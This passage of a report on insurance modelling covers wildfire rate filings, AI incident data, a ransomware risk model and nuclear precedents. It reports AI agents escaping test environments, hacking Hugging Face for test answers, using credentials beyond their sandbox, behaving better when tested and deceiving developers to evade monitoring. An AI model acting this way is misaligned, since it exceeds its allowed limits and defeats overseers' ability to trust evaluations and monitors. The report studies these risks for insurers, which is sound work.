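The Los Angeles fires broke out less than a month after the regulation took effect, and before the state had finished reviewing any wildfire model. The California Department of Insurance completed its first review, a six-month review of Verisk's model, in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025). The department then finished reviewing models from Karen Clark and Company (KCC) and Moody's, and announced that all insurers could use any of the three (California Department of Insurance, 2025).

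The California Department of Insurance gave its first approvals, to Mercury and CSAA, in December 2025. According to the department's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025), Mercury promised more than 38,000 additional policies in the long term, but only about 6,000 of them in the first two years, the regulation's usual deadline. In May 2026, the department approved a filing from Farmers, the state's second-largest home insurer. Six of the ten largest home insurance groups were then taking part, according to the department's *California's second largest home insurer joins Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026).

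The department's fact sheet of 20 May 2026 lists nine filings.

| Insurer | Status in May 2026 | Average rate change | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAA | Approved | +6.9% | 1 March 2026 |
| USAA | Approved | +6.9% | 30 April 2026 |
| Mercury | Approved | +6.9% | 1 July 2026 |
| Pacific Specialty | Approved | +6.8% | 1 July 2026 |
| Farmers | Approved | +1.5% | 15 September 2026 |
| California Casualty | Pending | +6.9% | Not set |
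| Horace Mann | Pending | +8.5% | Not set |
| Travelers | Pending | +2.7% | Not set |
| AAA SoCal | Pending | +6.9% | Not set |

The California Department of Insurance describes these as requests for 6.9% or less, although Horace Mann's is higher. It counts them among the first signs of an improving market and stresses that the insurers have committed to stay and grow in California.

The figures are weak evidence of what the models imply. According to E&E News, a request for 7% or more triggers a longer public review. Five of the nine insurers asked for exactly 6.9%, and a sixth got 6.8%. Nine groups of policies would be very unlikely to produce such similar results by chance, so several of these insurers probably asked for less than their models supported to avoid the review. If so, they may ask for more increases of this size in later years. The table also shows changes in the whole homeowners'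 rate, of which wildfire is only one part, and a small average increase can include large increases for particular houses.

The department also states that California had no rate spikes or mass cancellations after the Los Angeles fires, unlike after earlier disasters. But Insurance Journal reports that State Farm, which insures about one in five California homeowners, won a 17% rate increase after billions of dollars in losses, partly from those fires. State Farm isn't among the nine insurers on the department's list.

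Fewer homeowners are turning to the FAIR Plan. It added about 16,000 home policies in the first quarter of 2026, or 2.4%, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 a quarter from 2024 to September 2025. The department calls this an early sign that the market is recovering.

But the new rates can't have started the slowdown. The California Department of Insurance's *Momentum continues to build under Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara's Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026) shows that FAIR Plan growth had already dropped to about 20,000 policies in the last quarter of 2025, and the first model-based rate took effect only in March 2026. Insurers may have started expanding earlier because they expected approval. The FAIR Plan's own rates were also due to rise by an average of 29% on 15 October 2026, which gives homeowners another reason to look for other coverage. If the plan's growth slows further, it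 will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the use of wildfire models.

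## What loss data and models exist for severe AI incidents

Insurers have only a few years of AI incident reports, most with no cost recorded, and a handful of early attempts at modelling, compared with decades of records and several competing models for hurricanes and wildfires. Before an insurer can use the AI reports or models, it has to decide which incidents to count.

### Deciding what counts as severe

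California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts "societal-scale" risks at more than $50 billion and describes them as almost uninsurable in private markets. AI policies now have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, so an insurer could reasonably use a lower threshold and call an incident severe if one cause leads to at least $100 million of losses or ten deaths.

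Whether the record already contains an AI loss above $1 billion depends on which kinds of harm count. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a framework from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, lists real cases. The largest is a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose pirated books the company had used to train its Claude models. That settlement counts if legal claims over training data are included, but not if an AI system must cause the harm through its outputs or actions. In a much smaller case on the list, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000 and contained invented citations.

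An insurer must also separate failures that affect one customer from those that affect many customers through a shared cause. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) does this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If a provider covers N customers and ordinary claims average m per customer a year, it should expect to pay N × m a year. A failure of the underlying model, with annual probability q and an average loss of L per customer, adds q × N × L to that expected annual cost.

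Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, ordinary claims average $1,000 per customer per year, and a model failure has a 1% annual chance of costing every customer $100,000. Ordinary claims and the model failure each add $10 million to the average annual loss. If ordinary claims are independent, they will cost roughly $10 million every year. The model failure will cost nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion in the other. Selling more policies makes ordinary claims more predictable, but it also makes the $1 billion loss larger. The risk that one event will cause losses for many customers at once is called accumulation risk.

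Because the AI market is concentrated, a failure at one provider can cause losses at many companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, which should help in an outage. A backup helps less when nobody notices the flaw, and agents often fail by producing wrong answers that look plausible. Losses can also accumulate without a shared provider, for example if a court ruling makes many companies liable at once or an attack works against every model.

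### The incident record

The AI Incident Database collects incidents from news reports and volunteers. George Washington University keeps a database of AI lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enforcement figures, such as the number of accounts they ban and the number of reports they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The table compares these sources with insurers' claims data and with the reports that new laws require.

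| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Cost | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents | Failures without publicity | Rarely | No |
| University lawsuit database | Suits filed, mostly in the US | Harm that never reaches a court | No | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures | Complaints, removed content, banned accounts, child-safety reports | Most other harms and other firms | No | No |
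| Insurers' claims | Losses that customers claim for | Uninsured and excluded losses | Yes | Usually only company size or revenue |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act reports | Critical safety incidents at leading developers | Most failures at companies that use AI | No | No |
| EU AI Act reports | Serious incidents with high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Less serious failures | Mostly not public | Mostly not public |

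Insurance claims are the best source of cost data, but insurers rarely share them, and many don't mention AI. Most AI losses now fall under cyber, professional liability or general liability policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them, which insurers call silent coverage. A claims department could record the same chatbot error as a technology failure or as professional negligence, so a search for "AI claims" would miss much of the total.

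Insurers can't be sure which types of policy will cover losses from severe AI incidents. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid of six kinds of AI event against eleven types of policy, which CyberCube left blank for each insurer to fill in. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills in a similar grid, with 55 threats and 26 insurance products and exclusions. It draws mainly on insurers' public statements, so it shows what insurers advertise, not what they have paid.

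Policies written specifically for AI will produce cleaner data, but few have existed long enough to help. Leung and colleagues date Munich Re's cover for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, to 2018, and Armilla's broader liability cover to April 2025. Other insurers are adding AI exclusions, which will distort the record because claims can fall even if the number of incidents doesn't. Changing the minimum size of a recorded hurricane loss distorts hurricane data in the same way.

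The new reporting laws cover some of the severe cases. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include some near misses, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, but need not include the cost or the amount of use. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no reports under it yet. Trout and colleagues note that much of the information reported under the EU AI Act will go only to regulators.

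Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that records each incident's estimated losses, its causes and the AI model involved. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, because developers have little reason to volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses.

### Incidents per unit of use

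Estimating the frequency of AI incidents requires a measure of AI use as well as a count of incidents. If reported incidents double while use grows tenfold, the rate per use falls by 80%. Road safety statistics use deaths per mile driven, and Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent measure for AI.

Trout and colleagues' incident index combines four series: the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. When cleaning the data, they removed four duplicates from 415 lawsuit entries and kept the 173 filed from 2023 to 2025 that involved generative AI or similar systems. Their usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to balance the consumer measures. They set each series to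 1 in 2023 where data allowed, then averaged the series within each index.

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage was 19.6% of its 2023 level. Leaving out any one series gave a ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%. The ratio clearly fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. The exception relied only on the companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

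This is reasonable evidence that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that AI became safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that the media report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If the share of incidents recorded fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, the true incident rate per use would hardly have changed. The usage figures have problems too, since newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google's total includes the AI in its search engine.

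The comparison with the most closely matched data shows the smallest improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%, while the main index fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some improvement, but the difference shows how much the measured improvement depends on what counts as an incident.

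The index also doesn't measure severity, because it mixes banned accounts with lawsuits over deaths. If severe cases had grown from 0.1% to 0.6% of all incidents, the rate of severe incidents per use would have risen by about 18% (0.196 × 6 = 1.18) while the index fell by 80%. Trout and colleagues believe the worst incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025.

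The right measure of exposure for an insurer depends on how it sets premiums. Suppose it covers the same 1,000 companies in 2023 and 2025, and both their use and their incidents grow in line with the indices. The incident rate per use falls by 80%, but each company has 3.8 times as many incidents. An insurer that set premiums by company size, as many do, would collect too little even though the technology appeared to be improving. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on actual use, with data from the model providers.

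### Matching AI evidence to the parts of a catastrophe model

Some evidence exists for each of the five parts of a catastrophe model that Saleh lists in *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future*.

| Part of the model | For a hurricane | Possible source for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Simulated storms with annual rates | Accumulation scenarios, expert estimates | Tested annual rates |
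| Hazard | Wind speed at each address | How far a flaw or outage spreads | A map of which companies depend on which models |
| Vulnerability | Damage at a given wind speed | System tests and red-teaming | A link from test failures to losses |
| Exposure | Insured buildings and their values | Model usage and the tasks involved | Usage data for each policyholder |
| Financial module | Deductibles and limits | Policy wording | Agreement on which policies respond |

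Insurers could fill most of these gaps by collecting information that already exists. Model providers know how much each customer uses their systems, and insurers can rewrite unclear policies. But nobody has the information on annual rates for severe events.

### Using tests to set prices

Trout and colleagues propose a premium that multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk. Until insurers have enough claims, they would estimate the probability from performance evaluations, which run a system many times on realistic tasks and count its failures. Unlike claims, which come from older systems, these tests measure the customer's current system. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers as a precedent, arguing that they judged the risk accurately in the 1970s with very little loss data, helped by engineers'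 inspections.

Tests can measure common failures well. If a customer service agent gives wrong refund advice in 50 of 10,000 realistic tests, the insurer can estimate a rate of 0.5% and multiply it by the number of conversations and the average cost of an error. A run of tests without a severe failure, like a run of years without a severe storm, only puts an upper limit on the rate. If 10,000 tests produce no severe failure, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, so a company that runs a million tasks a year could still have 300 severe failures a year. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million tasks, testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

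Trout and colleagues suggest estimating severity by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm. They argue that this bounds the upper end of the losses, but the worst result testers find is only a lower limit on the worst possible result, because a more skilled attacker might find something worse. Red-teaming also can't show how often real attackers will try. It is most useful for comparing customers. If testers can make one company's agent send unauthorised payments but not another's, the first company should pay more.

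Neither kind of test measures accumulation risk when it examines one system at a time. Even 10,000 tests of one company's agent provide almost no information about the chance that thousands of companies' agents will fail on the same day.

### A ransomware model in detail

A causal risk model tries to connect what an AI system can do with the losses that follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers mostly measure capabilities, for example with hacking tests, and that these measurements are only inputs to a risk estimate. The estimate also depends on factors such as who would misuse the system, against whom and with what result.

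The research group SaferAI built such models for cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one, they calculate

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The analysis starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. In the most detailed scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt data, and demand a ransom. The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance of completing every step, and the estimate for each step assumes that the previous one worked.

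| Baseline input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
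| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Obtaining a ransom | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the chance of success at each step, from getting in to encrypting files, gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would therefore complete about 128 attacks, and about 38 of these would end in a ransom. These figures are rough because the full model uses the whole range for each input.

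The inputs come from long chains of assumptions. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of groups by starting with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled groups, that 40% of the skilled groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those groups both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that subset got in through a software flaw. This left about ten groups.

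Murray and colleagues had three estimates of the number of attempts a year (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200. The estimate of 350 is doubtful. It assumes that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that a group has ten people. But several of the figures behind it are for each affiliate, a term the model uses elsewhere for a whole group. If those figures apply to groups, the estimate should be about 35. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers partly so that others can find disagreements like this one.

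The next step was to estimate how AI changes each input. The study used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and selected tasks of increasing difficulty from each. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated what each input would become if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given task. The experts worked separately, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. This took so much time that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing the roles of five different experts.

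A simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Because the inputs are multiplied, the expected loss would rise by 144% if AI raised each of the four main factors by 25%.

The main results are multiples of the baseline loss. With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was generally higher still with an AI system that could complete every benchmark task. In the two scenarios where the loss fell, Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. The part of the fall caused by the narrower ranges reflects a flaw in the method and isn't evidence about crime.

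In the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once these estimates were multiplied together, Claude's and the experts' results for the increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The results also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues' "current" AI could complete 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The higher setting may now be more relevant than the "current" one.

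Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Insurers face a further difficulty because the model estimates the average annual loss and the uncertainty around that average, but not the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Its 128 attacks are separate crimes against separate companies, whereas a hurricane damages many properties at once. Murray and colleagues also note that experts find rare, extreme losses hard to estimate, and that modelling these losses separately would probably be more accurate.

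The method works least well for new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, which gave them a baseline to adjust. The baseline for an attack that has not happened yet is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

An advantage of numerical estimates is that later data can prove them wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If damage does not rise in the yearly figures, researchers know they must revise the model. This check could work for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but not for an event expected once a century.

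### Accumulation scenarios

CyberCube approaches the problem from the other end, by listing events that could affect many policies. Laux and colleagues divide them into six families.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design creates legal liability | Copyright claims over training data |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information | Invented citations in a report |
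| Automated decision failure | The AI itself takes a harmful action | A test agent hacks another company |
| Physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm | Misdirected infrastructure |
| Adversarial exploitation | AI gives attackers new methods | Deepfake fraud |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared AI provider fails | An outage or a flawed model update |

In the third example, from July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find answers to the test. Insurers that plan only for criminals or technical breakdowns would have missed such an event, since nobody attacked OpenAI and the agent was pursuing its assigned task.

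The families help an insurer check that it hasn't forgotten a type of loss, but they are categories, not simulated events with annual rates. Suppose an insurer estimates that a flawed update at one provider would cost its customers $1 billion in total. The average annual loss is $50 million if this happens once in 20 years but $2 million if it happens once in 500 years, and the insurer can't determine the rate from the scenario, however detailed it is.

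Of the work modelling firms released in 2026, CyberCube's framework seems the closest to an AI catastrophe model. In July, Trout and colleagues were still urging firms such as Moody's and Verisk to start modelling AI catastrophes. They asked for scenarios with defined events, maximum losses and losses at return periods of 100 or 250 years. They also estimated that at most 50 people worldwide work full time on failures that arise when many AI agents interact. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in more of this research, but the group also includes staff from Moody's, the broker Aon and several universities.

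### What cyber catastrophe models can offer

Cyber insurance is the nearest working precedent because one software flaw or cloud outage, like a severe AI incident, can affect thousands of companies. According to Laux and colleagues, CyberCube describes each event by its attacker, its method, the shared technology through which losses accumulate, and its impact. Moody's has a catalogue of simulated cyber events that insurers can run against their policies, much like a hurricane event set.

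*Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST* (Lister, Lawrence and Ali) describes how Moody's used the catalogue after an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025. The firm chose simulated events that resembled the outage, weighted them, and sent the list to insurers so that they could estimate their losses. Like the quick estimates after Hurricane Andrew and the Los Angeles fires, this used the model for severity, not frequency.

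Cyber modellers can learn more from recent losses about the severity of events than about their frequency. Uddagiri, in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, reports that an attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 cost an estimated £1.9 billion, and that attacks on three British retailers together cost £270 million to £440 million. Uddagiri doesn't count any event of 2025 as truly systemic.

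Modellers must base the rates of the largest cyber events on very few cases, expert judgement and assumptions about attackers. Suppose one truly systemic event occurred in the nine years from 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread around the world, to 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the annual rate would run from about 0.003 to 0.62, or from once in 360 years to more than once every two years. Two firms could choose rates that differ by a factor of 100, and both would be consistent with the record. By comparison, four hurricane models that could draw on 125 years of Texas landfalls differed by a factor of almost seven on extreme gusts.

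The true rate of cyber events also changes faster than that of hurricanes, because criminals change their methods and companies change their software. Uddagiri notes that attackers now often exploit flaws within hours of disclosure, partly because AI tools help them. A model fitted to data from before those tools would probably underestimate how often attacks happen today.

An insurer could still adapt parts of a cyber model. An outage at an AI provider resembles a cloud outage, so the same methods could estimate how many customers would lose service and for how long. But Laux and colleagues point out that scans from outside a company can show that it uses Claude, but not what for. The same outage might delay a few document summaries at one company and stop every payment at another.

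Cyber models are less useful for harmful advice, bad decisions by agents and physical accidents, which may involve neither an attacker nor a breach. They are least useful for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that no relevant historical data exist for this risk, and that each frontier AI risk may involve several interacting scenarios instead of one main one. An event set would need a separate rate for each scenario, and at present each rate would be an expert's guess.

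## Whether blending can estimate the frequency of severe AI incidents

An insurer can put AI incident reports and a scenario model into the same formula that combines a hurricane record with a catastrophe model. The formula always produces an estimate, so the insurer needs to check how much of that estimate comes from evidence and how much from numbers the analyst chose.

### A calculation with invented numbers

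Suppose a scenario model gives a rate of 0.02 a year for AI incidents that would each cost an insurer $1 billion. Nobody has tested this rate, so the analyst chooses a very wide prior, with a = 0.25 and b = 12.5. Its mean is 0.02 and its standard deviation is 0.04. Under this prior, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher than about once in 10 years, and a 50% chance that it is lower than about once in 290 years.

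The analyst also has to decide how much old data should count, because the AI systems of three years ago differ from today's. One simple rule counts each year half as much as the year after it. The latest year then counts as 1, the one before as 0.5 and the one before that as 0.25. However long the record grows, it never exceeds two effective years:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

The updating formula used earlier for hurricanes, (a + N) ÷ (b + T), then gives these estimates:

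- with no event, 0.25 ÷ (12.5 + 2) = 0.017
- with one event in the latest year, 1.25 ÷ (12.5 + 2) = 0.086

A single event multiplies the estimate by five and raises the annual provision from $17 million to $86 million. The factor of five depends only on the prior, because dividing the second estimate by the first gives (a + 1) ÷ a, regardless of the length of the record. The table shows the result for three priors with the same mean of 0.02.

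| Prior | No event | One event | Second estimate ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.25, b = 12.5 | 0.017 | 0.086 | 5 |
| a = 1, b = 50 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 2 |
| a = 4, b = 200 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 1.25 |

The three analysts would charge almost the same price before any event, so nobody could tell from their prices how differently they would react to one.

Discounting older years leaves only two effective years of data, so even after 20 years without an incident, the 95% upper bound from the record alone is still 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 incidents a year. The discount also halves the weight of the incident after a year, which lowers the estimate from 0.086 to 0.052 even if nobody has fixed the cause. If the developer fixed the cause within a week, the estimate should have fallen much sooner.

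A gentler discount gives the record more weight. If each year counts 90% as much as the next, the record can reach 10 effective years, and the estimate after no event falls to 0.011. There are too few severe incidents to show which discount is right, but common failures can help, because an insurer can check how well last year's failure rates predicted this year's. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), insurance researcher Markus Gesmann explains that insurers already do something similar for extreme weather and self-driving cars, using Bayesian methods to judge how credible old data still are.

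### Why AI records are worth so little

Halving the value of each earlier year of data may still give old data too much weight. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or about eightfold a year. Insurers usually enter a new market with low limits and raise them as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues expect this approach to fail for AI because the data will be out of date before insurers have enough.

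Behaviour can also change from one model to the next. Suppose an AI model uses files or credentials from outside its test environment in 36% of trials, and its successor does so in 3%. A rate based on the first model would be 12 times too high for the second. A new ability could cause an equally large error in the other direction. Discounting old data can reduce such errors, but it can't show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

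Dependence on a few AI providers also reduces the amount of evidence. By early 1981, 73 American light-water nuclear reactors had accumulated 517 reactor-years. With three companies supplying most general-purpose AI models, three calendar years provide only about nine provider-years. At that pace, matching the reactor record would take more than 170 years. Counting each provider's customers separately wouldn't help, because they would all share any flaw in its model.

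Attacks also violate the formula's assumption that events arrive independently at a steady rate, because criminals copy attacks that work and companies then close the gaps. One successful attack could therefore mean that more are coming or that this kind of attack is nearly over. Cyber insurers' losses have changed suddenly before. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Their losses then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which insurers could not have predicted from their good results in earlier years. Trout attributes the rise mainly to criminals exploiting the pandemic and the move to remote work.

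Tests of current systems avoid the problem of old data, but insurers need to know whether the results predict losses. This has been hard to establish in nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that covers reactors' liability to the public, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that the surcharges correlate with regulators' reports and with an industry safety index. The agreement is encouraging, but there have been too few accidents to show whether sites with higher surcharges are more likely to have one.

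An AI insurer could learn within a year or two whether customers with worse test results make more small claims, but not whether they have more severe incidents. If an AI system behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low by an unknown factor, and repeating the test won't correct the error.

### What nuclear insurers got right

The best argument for trying anyway is that nuclear insurers seem to have estimated the risk of a rare accident better than the government did. Trout writes that a 1981 study of premiums found that insurers put the frequency of a serious accident at roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated 1 in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 review of accident data showed the insurers' figure was more accurate. The original sources support part of Trout's account.

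The figure of 1 in 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. No insurer had stated it. They worked backwards from premiums, using the formula

probability = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from maximum events ÷ cover.

Property insurers charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover on one reactor. Chernick and colleagues assumed that expenses took 30% of the premium and that accidents that used up the whole cover caused 75% of losses. The lowest premium then gives a yearly chance of such an accident of 1 × 0.7 × 0.75 ÷ 300 = 0.00175, or 1 in 571, and the highest gives 1 in 327. After adjusting for investment income and refunds, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

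The same method gave much wider ranges for two pools owned by the power companies, because outsiders did not know how much each pool planned to rely on refunds or extra charges after an accident. One range ran from 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277, and the other from 1 in 757 to 1 in 64.

The two famous figures also describe different events. Chernick and colleagues were interested in accidents that close a reactor permanently and leave extra contamination. The 1-in-20,000 figure is for a melting core, and comes from the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. Chernick and colleagues warned that the two figures were "not strictly comparable".

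More importantly, the premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American light-water reactors had had one accident of the relevant kind in 517 reactor-years. Insurers that charged as if the rate were 1 in 400 were roughly matching a record they already knew, so their premiums weren't a forecast.

*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) provides a fairer test because it uses premiums set before the accident. Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, had collected them in 1973 for a licensing hearing on the same plant. The premiums imply about one accident every 1,060 reactor-years with damage claims of about $25 million, the amount paid after Three Mile Island, whereas the government study implied one every 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years.

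The insurers' rate was therefore too low by a factor of about two, and the government's by a factor of about 66. One accident in 500 reactor-years is about 20 times as likely at the insurers' rate as at the government's. That is strong evidence to get from one event, but one event isn't enough to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 300 reactor-years from 1 in 2,000.

Wood also explains why a premium is a poor measure of how likely insurers think an accident is. Cover above $40 million cost $1,000 per $1 million, which implies a rate of 1 in 1,700 after expenses. But the manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would commit its money for a lower premium, so this part of the premium may have been a minimum price that had little to do with the chance of an accident.

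The 1992 review provides less support than Trout suggests. In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, Taylor (1992) answered the NRC chairman's question about how the risk had changed since the 1970s. Taylor reported that it had fallen and warned of "large uncertainties" in its absolute level, but didn't compare insurers' estimates with the government's. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the Reactor Safety Study's report number, also defended the government's figure, using experience from American, foreign and US Navy reactors to argue that the study had not underestimated the chance of a core melt.

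Nuclear engineers had good reason to be cautious about estimates of rare accidents. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A history published by the NRC acknowledges that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study presented its own very low probabilities with more confidence than its limited data justified.

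Blending wouldn't have corrected that overconfidence. The 1975 study gave a rate of 1 in 20,000, with a 90% range from five times lower to five times higher. A gamma prior with about that mean and spread has a = 0.62 and b = 12,500. If Three Mile Island counts as the kind of accident the study covered, one accident in 517 reactor-years gives a combined estimate of 1.62 ÷ 13,017, or about 1 in 8,000. That is still about 15 times lower than the observed rate, because the prior has as much weight as 12,500 reactor-years of data. With a prior as wide as the one in the AI example (a = 0.25, b = 5,000), the estimate would be about 1 in 4,400, which is still low. A model that leaves out ways for an accident to happen will underestimate the rate, and an analyst who doesn't know what is missing will probably make the prior too narrow as well.

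An estimate for another kind of rare accident is somewhat encouraging. Gesmann told the National Academies' workshop about a simple Bayesian estimate, made before any airliners had collided in mid-air, that gave a 14% chance of such a collision in any one year. From 1955 to 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths, or about 18% a year. The match is good but partly lucky, because the number of flights grew enormously over those 60 years.

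AI insurers have fewer advantages than nuclear insurers did. A reactor stays in one place and keeps much the same design for decades, and engineers can inspect it. Insurers also had a clear unit of exposure, the reactor-year, and American law made the operator responsible for paying victims up to a fixed limit. Trout (*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, 2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models and expects insurers to model the causes of accidents, because they will have too few losses to rely on. For now, insurers cover most AI losses under policies that don't mention AI, so there is no separate premium from which to calculate an implied rate.

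### Counting near misses

Nuclear regulators got more evidence from the same years of operation by studying "precursors", events that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, had recommended making more use of operating data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had Oak Ridge National Laboratory analyze the precursors.

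Analysts estimate the chance that each precursor would have ended in core damage, given what had already failed. They add up the chances for each year's precursors and divide the total by the number of reactor-years. Taylor calls the result the core damage index. An actual accident counts as 1, so Three Mile Island made up nearly all of the 1979 total of 1.05, even though analysts found 34 precursors that year. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accounted for 93% of that year's total.

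The most dangerous precursors almost disappeared in the 1980s, while minor ones continued at a fairly constant rate. Weighting the events by severity therefore revealed an improvement that a simple count of near misses would have mostly hidden.

An insurer or regulator could do the same for AI. The table gives invented figures for one year.

| Near miss | Number | Chance that each becomes severe | Expected severe incidents |
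|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries a forbidden action and a monitor blocks it | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| The monitor misses it but an employee stops it | 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| It affects several companies before anyone stops it | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Total | 56 | | 0.020 |

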